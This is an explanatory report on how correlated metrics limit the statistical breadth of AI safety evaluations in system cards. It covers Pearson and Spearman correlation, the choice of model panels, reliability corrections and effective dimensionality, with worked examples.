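# Correlated metrics and the breadth of AI safety evaluations

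## How a long list of safety scores can measure few things

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, giving the model's results on capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single language model, is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas, including cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and the model's own welfare. Most areas contain several evaluations, many of which produce several numbers.

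Each safety score is a separate piece of evidence only if it can vary independently of the others. If the models that do well on one test are always the ones that do well on another, the second test adds little information about how the models differ, whatever it is called. Researchers study this overlap with correlations and with methods that psychologists developed for intelligence and personality tests.

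### What rests on a system card

The developer is the first to read a model's safety scores. Anthropic judged from its evaluations that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released the public version with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited that model's capabilities as the reason for a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

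Outside evaluators also use the scores. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced models, based its preliminary judgement of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research partly on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, which Anthropic supplied along with answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Input from outside testers contributes to Anthropic's risk determinations and launch decisions. Anthropic engages these testers under the framework it uses to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

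It is less clear how anyone gets from so many numbers to one decision. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, complained of the next card in the series, "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," though he also thought that most of the resulting decisions were good (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Still, the number of scores can sway such an informal judgement. Twenty favourable scores feel like more evidence than five, but whether they are depends on how the scores relate to one another.

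### Benchmarks, metrics and the score matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In it, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", which is the correct answer.

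A metric is any number that a developer reports, whether it comes from a benchmark or a less standardized test, such as a simulated conversation that another model grades. One benchmark can supply several metrics. BBQ, for instance, has an accuracy score and a bias score.

To see whether metrics are correlated, a researcher needs scores from a set of many models, called the model panel. The scores form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per metric (or, at a finer grain, one column per item). Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Nobody can compute a correlation from one row, and a system card for one model contains only one full row, plus a few partial rows for the model's predecessors and competitors.

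### Correlation in a table of five models

The following scores are invented. Each is a percentage, and higher is better.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks resisted | Toxic text avoided | Honest under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 99 | 70 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 98 | 40 |
| C | 85 | 50 | 97 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 96 | 80 |
| E | 50 | 30 | 90 | 50 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. For each model, take its distance from the average of each column, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by a quantity that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

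r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are a model's two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. Refusals average 80, so the five models' distances from the average are 15, 10, 5, 0 and −30. Jailbreak resistance averages 50, with distances of 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20. The products add up to 1,000 and the divisor is about 1,118, so r is about 0.89. The correlation between refusals and toxic text is exactly 1, although refusals range over 45 points and toxic text over only 9. Pearson's measure ignores the level and scale of the scores.

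The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. Where no models tie, it reduces to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Refusals, jailbreak resistance and toxic text all put the models in the order A, B, C, D, E, so every d is 0 and each pair correlates at 1. Honesty puts them in the order D, A, C, E, B. Against refusals the rank differences are 1, 3, 0, 3 and 1, their squares add up to 20, and the correlation is exactly 0. (Pearson's figure for the same pair is 0.22, and it is positive only because model E scores so far below the others on refusals.)

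Audits often use ranks instead of raw scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty. An easy test and a hard test of the same skill can produce very different scores but rank the models in the same order. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 tests of the spatial understanding that robots need, and the average score ranged from 30 on the hardest test to 82 on the easiest.

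A reader who has seen the refusal column of the invented table can predict how the models rank on jailbreaks and toxic text. Only the honesty column adds a ranking that the reader could not have predicted, so the table's four columns show two ways in which the models differ.

The individual scores are still informative. Even if model A's first place was predictable, it is useful to know that 30 per cent of jailbreaks succeed against it. A real audit would need far more than five models, because two unrelated metrics have a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five models in the same order.

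The correlation between two metrics also depends on which models are tested. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, correlate at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188 of them. Their explanation is that larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, which hides the negative correlation when models of all sizes are pooled.

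### Content coverage and statistical breadth

A system card's table of contents shows its content coverage, which is the range of risks and behaviours that the evaluations name and test. Statistical breadth is the number of separate ways in which the scores distinguish the models being compared. A suite of evaluations can have wide content coverage but little statistical breadth, or the reverse.

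The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether models can use software functions correctly, across 20 categories. Sha and Zhao found that a single dimension accounts for 81 per cent of the variation among models on it. The categories for simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, mostly test one skill. The pair found a similar pattern in the 14 subject scores of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test that spans the sciences and the humanities.

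BigCodeBench, by contrast, has one label, practical coding, but 93 per cent of its task pairs correlate only weakly, and its results contain eight or nine dimensions that chance does not explain. A list of topics is evidently a poor guide to how many things a benchmark measures, because it can overstate or understate the number.

Low breadth is not a fault in a test that aims to measure one thing, and covering several topics can be useful even when their scores are correlated. Suppose child-safety scores rise and fall with general refusal scores across every model in a panel. A developer still has reason to run the child-safety test, because the next model may break the pattern and a child-safety failure would matter in itself. But the developer cannot present the two results as independent confirmation that the model is safe.

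### What duplicates do to a reader's judgement

If three tests each pass a dangerous model one time in ten and their errors are independent, a dangerous model passes all three one time in a thousand. If the tests always err together, it passes all three one time in ten. The published results look the same in both cases. Correlated scores remove the grounds for assuming independence, but they do not prove that the errors coincide, since three sound tests of a single trait would also correlate. If all three tests measure a single trait, a model that is dangerous because of a different trait passes them all.

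Averages raise a different problem, because an average counts a trait as many times as the suite measures it. Ranking the models in the invented table by their average position over the four columns puts model B second and model D fourth. Refusals, jailbreaks and toxic text agree completely, so they can be merged into one column. Averaging that column with honesty puts D second and B fourth.

Navasardyan and Davtyan found that two pairs of their 12 benchmarks ranked models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. When they merged each pair into one score and averaged again, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o rose nine places, and MiMo-Embodied-7B, a robotics model, fell nine. They do not present the new ranking as the correct one, because merging is itself a choice, but the size of the shift shows how much a model's rank depended on which benchmarks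 were in the suite and how they were grouped. General leaderboards have the same weakness. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard behave like about two independent scores, and Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between one pair of the six.

Duplicate tests also use up effort. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end H200 chips for their matrix, even though they used short, automatically scored tests and at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. A developer who measures refusal a second time could have spent that time on a behaviour that no test yet covers.

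### Hidden traits, convergence and discrimination

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman gave the explanation that later work builds on for why different tests agree. He tested how finely children in a village school could discriminate in three senses, and obtained three gradings of their intelligence from different people. All nine correlations between the senses and the gradings were positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25. If the senses and intelligence were unrelated, the correlations should have scattered around zero. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman concluded that whatever the three gradings had in common was the same as whatever the three sensory tests had in common.

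Spearman's general principle was that a correlation beyond chance indicates "something common to both series". Researchers can't observe this common element directly, so they infer it from the pattern of scores. He pointed out that two people's fortunes will rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same stock, but the correlation alone does not show which stock it is. He also allowed that the common element might be a group of functions rather than a single one.

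Model size is one possible common factor behind language models' safety scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that size predicts performance so strongly that a hidden ability inferred from benchmark scores can be little more than a proxy for parameter count. Human test-takers have no equivalent of model size. Several safety scores may therefore share an element that none of their designers meant to measure.

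*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) used correlations to check what a test measures. Tests of the same trait should agree even when they use different methods (convergence), and tests of different traits should agree less (discrimination). Researchers tended to neglect the second requirement. A test can fail it by correlating too highly with a test it was supposed to differ from.

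Campbell and Fiske's classic case was a test of social intelligence from George Washington University. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each part correlated more strongly with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. They concluded that the data wholly failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension.

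They also warned that every test combines a trait with a method, and that the method alone can make results agree. In early studies of ratings, judgements of a teacher's intelligence correlated at 0.63 with judgements of the same teacher's voice, probably because a rater's overall impression of the teacher influenced both, rather than because intelligence and voice are linked. Safety metrics could likewise correlate because they share a question format or use the same AI model as the judge.

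BBQ is a present-day parallel to the social intelligence test. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. The gym item suggests a reason, since a model may answer "John" either because it is biased or because it reasons badly and misses that the text leaves the matter open. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a rising score may reflect better reasoning and give readers little evidence about bias.

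To audit a safety report, the auditor assembles a score matrix, checks how noisy it is, and estimates how many dimensions it contains. The auditor then works out what those dimensions are, checking in particular whether they reflect general capability or shared methods. The developer needs these results before deciding which metrics to keep, drop or add, and before stating in the system card how many distinct things the evaluations measure.

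## Assembling the scores: which models, which metrics, how much noise

Before computing correlations, an auditor must decide which models to compare, how finely to divide their scores, how to handle missing scores, and how many times to repeat each test. Any of these choices can hide the overlap between two metrics or make independent metrics look like duplicates.

### Strong and weak models in one panel

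Suppose that two metrics both depend on a model's general strength, g, and that each also depends on something of its own. The scores are then X = g + u and Y = g + v. If u and v each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between the metrics is

r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + 1)

In a panel that runs from tiny models to the largest ones, g might have a variance of 4, and r would be 0.8. Frontier models (the strongest available) are closer in strength, so the variance among them might be 0.25, and r would be 0.2 even though the tests are the same. If strength raises one score and lowers the other, a wider panel makes the correlation more negative.

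Real benchmarks show the same effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These figures depend heavily on the models' release dates. One benchmark has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch AI points out that models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from those on other benchmarks.

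Kearns measured how much of the agreement between task scores comes from model size. Across 4,395 models, scores on 19 tasks from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard had an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict its score from the number of parameters, and correlated the residuals. The average fell to 0.48 and a few pairs became slightly negative, so size accounted for some of the agreement, but well under half of it.

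The right panel of models depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether a suite can separate its next model from its closest rivals needs strong recent models. A claim about AI models in general should rest on a wide panel. Narrow panels are usually also small, so a sensible compromise is to collect scores for many models, analyse them all, and then repeat the analysis on the strongest or newest. Desai and colleagues split their 53 models at October 2024 and recomputed nine main results in each half. Eight held in both halves, and the ninth kept its direction but lost precision.

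### Why MATH and MuSR disagree in one panel and agree in another

The correlation between MATH and MuSR is a harder case. It is about +0.5 across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard but −0.64 in the curated subset of 188 models. If model size fully explained this reversal, as Sha and Zhao's account suggests, controlling for size in the full set should reveal the negative correlation.

Model size accounts for part of the positive correlation in the full leaderboard, but there is little reason to think it explains why the correlation is negative in the curated subset. When Sha and Zhao adjusted for size in the 3,502 models whose parameter counts they could extract, the correlation fell from about +0.5 to +0.32. In the curated subset, the same adjustment barely changed the correlation, which was −0.63 afterward. Sha and Zhao allow that selection or training style may also matter. The correlation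 is positive in all seven slices of the full leaderboard that they checked, some of which group models by size. In the curated subset, it is negative even among models of similar size, both for the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (−0.68) and for the 50 larger ones (−0.30).

The subset consists of the 188 models with public scores for each subtask, and it over-represents well-known models. Selection of this kind can create a negative correlation by itself. If models become well known by being good at either mathematics or the reasoning that MuSR tests, models that are bad at both are left out, and the remaining models that are weak in one tend to be strong in the other. Developers of popular models may also have trained them hard on mathematics at the expense of other reasoning. The published figures can't separate these explanations, so an auditor should report how the models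 were selected as well as how many there are.

### How many models are enough

A correlation from a few models is a rough estimate. A standard method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher gives an approximate 95 per cent interval. Convert the correlation to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert both ends back to correlations. For r = 0.5, z is 0.549. With seven models the margin is 1.96/√4, or 0.98, so z runs from −0.431 to 1.529 and the correlation from −0.41 to 0.91. The same calculation for other cases gives:

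| Observed correlation | 7 models | 20 models | 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.41 to 0.91 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible both with near-duplicate metrics and with a moderate trade-off between them. Fifty models rule out both. (The intervals are for Pearson correlations of roughly bell-shaped scores; those for rank correlations are slightly wider.)

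In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correlations can appear by chance in small sets of models. They compared safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Two safety scores were unrelated across their panel of 18 models, but a quarter of the random sets of seven they drew from it showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, about as many as chance predicts. Their own early finding of a trade-off in seven models had also disappeared when they added more models. They calculated that even with 18 models, a true correlation must be about 0.62 for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

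Adding metrics creates more pairs that can correlate by chance. Twenty metrics form 190 pairs. If all of them were unrelated and the panel had 20 models, nine or ten pairs would still show correlations beyond 0.44 in size, and an auditor searching the matrix for a striking pair would find one.

Missing scores shrink the panel further, because a correlation can use only models that have both scores. Epoch AI required at least five shared models for each pair of metrics. With only five models, the average correlation in its data, 0.73, would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.98. The average over many pairs is less noisy, but a single correlation based on five models is too uncertain to justify keeping or dropping a metric.

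### Models from the same family

Fisher's formula treats every model as a separate observation. But the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard represent only 64 architectures, and many differ from a related model only in size or in a late stage of training. An auditor learns much less from ten versions of one model than from ten unrelated models.

The usual remedy is to resample whole families. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from 31 families. Their method, called a cluster bootstrap, goes as follows:

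1. Draw 31 families at random, allowing the same family to come up more than once.
2. Put every model from each drawn family into a new panel.
3. Recompute the correlation.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval.

Each family is missing from about 36 per cent of the new panels, so a correlation that depends on one family will vary widely across them.

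Resampling by developer is stricter, because a company may use similar safety training across all its model families. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between two measures of compliance with harmful requests, one for agents and one for jailbreaks, after adjusting for scores on knowledge tests. For 19 independent models, Fisher's formula would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Resampling the eight developers gave a wider interval of 0.17 to 0.97, which is still approximate because there are so few developers.

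A simpler check is to recompute the correlation, leaving out one developer's models at a time. Wang and colleagues correlated scores on R-Judge, which tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, with scores on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the data it reads. The correlation was 0.30 over 21 models, but it ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 depending on which of the nine developers they left out.

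Sometimes only the developer knows a model's ancestry. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method that infers ancestry from a model's answers. PhyloLM uses a measure from genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the model's reply as the variant of that gene. Models that often produce the same variants are probably related, so an auditor can group them.

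### Items, categories or whole benchmarks

The columns of the matrix can be benchmark scores, scores for categories within a benchmark, or scores on single items. An auditor who wants to know how many things a system card measures would naturally use the metrics it reports. Item-level data can show whether one of those metrics mixes several traits, or whether two benchmarks test the same trait, but developers seldom publish it. Desai and colleagues used both benchmark-level and item-level data, though only 37 of their benchmarks had the right-or-wrong answers that their item analysis required.

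Using category scores instead of individual items can change the result. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that the second-largest dimension accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in category scores but 5 per cent in items. One likely reason is that category scores give a category with few items as much weight as one with many. Averaging can also hide differences between questions. MMLU-Pro's 14 subject scores have an average correlation of 0.95, and mathematics and physics reach 0.99, so the benchmark looks like a single test when scored by category, though its individual questions show more variety.

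Some of that variety is an artefact of right-or-wrong scoring. Two items that test exactly the same skill can look unrelated just because they differ in difficulty. If 90 per cent of models pass the easy item and 10 per cent pass the hard one, the correlation between them is only 0.11, even when every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. Converting graded scores to pass or fail has a similar effect. When Sha and Zhao did this to the leaderboard's six benchmark scores, their estimate of the number of dimensions rose by 60 to 80 per cent, depending on the pass mark.

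Whatever the level, the columns should not overlap. A total score correlates with its parts because it is computed from them, so the matrix should contain either the total or the parts, not both. Kearns also merged tasks that the leaderboard had split into three by difficulty. Each would otherwise have entered the matrix as three nearly identical columns.

### Direction, gaps and ceilings

A higher score is better on some published metrics, such as the refusal rate on harmful requests, and worse on others, such as the attack success rate. Reversing a metric changes only the sign of its correlations, but a reader who misses the reversal will mistake agreement for a trade-off, and an average that mixes the two kinds of metric is meaningless. The auditor should therefore orient every metric so that higher means safer, and write down what "safer" includes. Wang and colleagues scored AgentHarm,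 a test of harmful tasks for agents, as one minus the share of each task completed. On that scale, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe, just like one that refuses.

Missing scores are a problem when the reason they are missing is related to the score. Kearns dropped 181 models with incomplete results after checking that the gaps had no visible relation to model size, release date or performance. Filling gaps is riskier. Sha and Zhao replaced missing item results, under 5 per cent of their data, with the model's own average. This makes each filled entry consistent with the model's other results, so it would push correlations up if more results were missing.

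On InjecAgent the gaps were far from random, because more capable models produced more usable outputs. The share of usable outputs ranged from 39 to 100 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable output on 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32 per cent of those. Its score is 12 per cent if every unusable output counts as a successful attack and 74 per cent if every one counts as safe. Wang and colleagues computed their correlations under both assumptions, which tests whether the results depend on the gaps. The sizes of the correlations changed but the broad conclusions did not.

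Desai and colleagues scored refusals as incorrect on every benchmark with objectively correct answers. On one of these, a test of hazardous knowledge called WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 questions. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that the model doesn't know the answers or that it won't give them.

Scores can also reflect whether models follow the answer format. On one reading test, the instructions required a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues removed this test and three others after comparing model rankings with those in HELM, an older collection of results. Only three models appeared in both sources, so the comparison could reveal only gross failures.

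They removed four more benchmarks because the scores had saturated: the best model led the median model by less than 5 per cent of the scale. When most models score near the ceiling, they mostly tie or differ only by noise. The metric then correlates with nothing and can be mistaken for an independent dimension. A harder version of the test may restore the differences. When Wang and colleagues used one jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, but averaging over three templates left none at the ceiling. Repeating the prompts can also help. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similarly high scores on a standard safety test differed more in how often they failed when they received the same prompts many times. A saturated metric can't contribute to an estimate of breadth, but it can still belong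 in the system card, since it may be worth knowing that a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests.

### How noise hides agreement

Every score contains some noise. A model may answer differently on a second run, the test's items are a sample of those its designers could have written, and an AI judge may grade the same answer in two ways. To see what this does to a correlation, write each observed score as a true score plus noise:

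X = T + E and Y = U + F

Assume that the noise averages out to zero and is unrelated both to the true scores and to the noise in the other metric. The covariance of X and Y then equals the covariance of T and U, because the noise adds nothing to it. The noise does add to the variance of each metric. The reliability of X is the share of its variance across models that comes from true differences, ρ(X) = Var(T)/Var(X), and the reliability of Y is Var(U)/Var(Y). Therefore

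r(observed) = Cov(T, U) / √(Var(X) × Var(Y)) = r(true) × √(ρ(X) × ρ(Y))

If the true correlation is 0.9 and both reliabilities are 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The two metrics share 81 per cent of their true variation but appear to share only 40 per cent, so a suite of noisy metrics will look broader than it is.

Reliability also depends on the panel. Suppose the noise in a metric has a standard deviation of 3 points. The reliability is then 100/109, or 0.92, in a wide panel whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 9/18, or 0.5, in a frontier panel whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3. Weak correlations among frontier models can therefore come from real differences between the metrics or from models too similar for the tests to separate. The auditor needs a reliability estimate from the same panel to tell which.

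### Estimating reliability

The easiest way to estimate a test's reliability needs only item-level results from one run. This method splits the items at random into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Each half is noisier than the full test because it has fewer items. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the reliability of the full test as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more stable.

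Wang and colleagues obtained reliabilities of at least 0.96 for their tests with many items. Their test of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios had only two parts to compare, and these correlated at 0.54. That gives a reliability of 0.70, the value in the example above.

Split halves can't detect anything that shifts a whole run, such as the wording of the instructions or the behaviour of a simulated user. For that the auditor has to run the whole test several times. Reliability then comes from comparing how much a model's scores vary between runs with how much the models' averages vary from one another. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give the general formula for the average of K runs, where ρ is the reliability of one run:

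ρ(K) = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If a single run of a metric has a reliability of 0.7, averaging three runs raises it to 0.875, and averaging five raises it to 0.92. With three runs of each metric, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.79, instead of 0.63 with one run of each.

Single runs of safety tests can be very noisy. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports ten runs of a safety audit with a 100-point scale. For the safer models, the score from one run typically differed from the ten-run result by 8.3 points, and the score from nine runs differed by 0.9 points. The second figure understates the noise because the nine runs are among the ten. Noise can also differ between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, over five runs of one safety benchmark on the same models, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the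 base model.

What a repeat check shows depends on which step is repeated. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) graded identical outputs three times, and the scores hardly changed. This shows that the judge is consistent, but the models might still answer differently if run again. Stability across runs also doesn't make up for a small panel of models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of its questionnaire on 25 models, but cautions that this does not show that the same traits would emerge in a new set of models.

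### When to correct for noise

Spearman's 1904 correction estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by √(ρ(X) × ρ(Y)), where ρ(X) and ρ(Y) are the two reliabilities. It works badly when the reliabilities are low or uncertain, because small errors in a divisor near zero can change the result greatly. Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, and got impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of 100 image classes.

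Their alternative is to correct the correlation only if a significance test shows that both reliabilities are clearly above zero. The correction then divides by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals, which makes it smaller. In simulations with 500 units, this more than halved the error. Safety audits have far fewer than 500 models, so it is safer to report the uncorrected correlation alongside the reliabilities and the highest correlation they allow. An observed correlation of 0.63 is close to the maximum if that ceiling is 0.7, but well below it if the ceiling is 0.98.

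The ceiling can also show that a weak correlation is real. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines which questions a model answers differently when the prompt includes irrelevant text. The correlations between different models' patterns were near zero. But split halves of a single model's pattern correlated at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro and at 0.50 on a harder test, which implies reliabilities of about 0.84 and 0.67. Noise of that size could weaken a strong correlation but not bring it near zero, so the models were sensitive to different questions.

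This assumes that the noise in the two metrics is unrelated. If both come from the same run, chance variation in that run can move them together and inflate the correlation. In Li and Ni's image data, the noise in two scores from one training run correlated at 0.28. An auditor who takes an honesty score and a sycophancy score from the same set of conversations faces the same problem and can avoid it by taking each score from a different run.

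### When the developer publishes only a few rows

Correlations across the few rows in a system card mean little. Many rows are successive models from one developer, and if each generation improves on the last in most respects, nearly every pair of metrics will appear related.

Developers use different test methods, so adding rows from other developers' cards mixes those methods. Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points on a science test when the prompt contained no worked examples, and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. An outsider who combines published scores should confirm that the test settings match and leave the cell empty where they don't.

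For public benchmarks, a better option is to ignore the developer's own scores and study the benchmarks on other models. Desai and colleagues released item-level outputs and scores for all 53 models in their panel. Someone with a new metric can run it on some of those models and correlate the results with the existing scores, without rerunning the other benchmarks. However, the panel's most recent Claude model is Sonnet 4.5, and the correlations may differ among the newest models.

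Scores on private tests are harder for outsiders to assemble. The developer could run these tests on a few dozen public models and release the scores without revealing any test items. If it releases only error margins, outsiders can at least check whether the differences between the developer's own models exceed the noise. If it releases neither, they can describe what a private test covers but can't tell whether it adds anything to the other metrics in the card.

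## Estimating the number of independent dimensions

The 190 correlations among 20 metrics are hard to judge by eye. Effective dimensionality (ED) summarizes them in a single number, which is 1 if all the metrics are perfectly correlated and 20 if none are correlated. The calculation takes seconds once the score matrix is ready. Interpreting the result is harder, because chance, noise and the choice of models all affect it, and an ED of 2 does not always mean that a suite measures two things.

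### Eigenvalues

The first step is to rescale every metric so that its scores across the panel have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance then equals the number of metrics, so twenty metrics have a total variance of 20. The first component is the weighted sum of the metrics that varies most from model to model, using weights whose squares add up to 1. Without that rule, larger weights could increase the variance without limit. The variance of the first component is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as metrics. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so each one shows how much of it lies along its component.

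For two metrics with a positive correlation r, the components are their sum and their difference, with eigenvalues 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so nearly all the variation is between models that do well on both metrics and models that do badly on both.

In *Effective Dimensionality*, Del Giudice (2020) gives an example with four variables. If all four are perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0. If they form two unrelated pairs of duplicates, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. If all four are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1.

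### From eigenvalues to one number

ED is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Del Giudice's three cases give 16/16 = 1, 16/8 = 2 and 16/4 = 4, as expected. Physicists and neuroscientists call this formula the participation ratio and used it before Sha and Zhao applied it to AI benchmarks.

ED can be a fraction when the eigenvalues are unequal. In the invented table of five models near the start of this report, refusals, jailbreak resistance and toxic text ranked the models identically, and honesty ranked them in an unrelated order. The eigenvalues of the rank correlation matrix are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so ED is 16/10, or 1.6. The table contains two different rankings, but ED is below 2 because the honesty ranking comes from only one metric and so has less weight. Del Giudice defines ED as the number of equally important, unrelated dimensions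 that would produce the same overall amount of correlation. This number can be higher or lower than the number of traits behind the scores.

Two suites with the same ED can have different structures. Four metrics that form two pairs of duplicates have an ED of 2. Four metrics that all correlate with one another at 0.577 also have an ED of 2, although they might share just one trait, with the rest of each score being specific to its own test.

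An auditor also has to choose between correlations and covariances. Covariances keep each metric's original scale, so a metric with widely spread scores counts for more. For the invented table, ED is 1.6 with rank correlations, 1.70 with Pearson correlations and 1.85 with covariances. Toxic text barely affects the covariance figure because its scores span only nine points. Correlations are usually better for a system card because its metrics have unrelated scales. Covariances make more sense for pass-or-fail items, which share a scale.

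### Why more metrics may not help

The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. If k metrics all correlate at r, the matrix has k ones on its diagonal and k(k − 1) entries equal to r. Therefore

ED = k² / (k + k(k − 1)r²) = k / (1 + (k − 1)r²)

For ten metrics with pairwise correlations of 0.7, ED is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.49), or 1.85. The eigenvalues give the same answer. The first is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 and the other nine are 0.3 each, so the squares of all ten add up to 54.1 and ED is 100/54.1.

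As k grows, ED approaches 1/r², which is 2.04 when r is 0.7. A developer could add another 90 metrics of the same kind and ED would still be about 2. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, derived this ceiling for groups of neurons in the taste cortex of rats, and the algebra is the same for benchmarks:

| Number of metrics | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
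|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.68 | 2.50 | 1.69 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 5.52 | 3.08 | 1.85 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 7.38 | 3.48 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 10.09 | 3.88 | 2.02 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 11.11 | 4.00 | 2.04 | 1.23 |

Adding unrelated groups of metrics raises the limit on ED. Mazzucato and colleagues showed that the limit is Q/r² for Q unrelated groups, each with an internal correlation of r. If the ten metrics formed two unrelated groups of five, their ED would be 3.38 instead of 1.85, and the limit would be 4.08.

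The formula still works when the correlations differ, if r² is the average of the squared correlations. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* gives the general version, in which a higher average correlation or a wider spread around it lowers ED. Ten metrics with an average correlation of 0.3 have an ED of 5.52 if every pair is at 0.3, but only 3.82 if the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.3. Because squaring removes the sign, ED treats a strong trade-off between two metrics as overlap, just like strong agreement. In both cases, a reader can predict one score from the other.

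### How much averaging helps

A similar formula answers a different question. The average of k unrelated metrics, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 1/k. If the metrics all correlate at r, the variance of their average is

(k + k(k − 1)r) / k² = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average therefore varies as much as an average of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) uncorrelated metrics. For ten metrics with a correlation of 0.7, this effective sample size is 10/7.3, or 1.37. As more metrics are added, it approaches 1/r, or 1.43.

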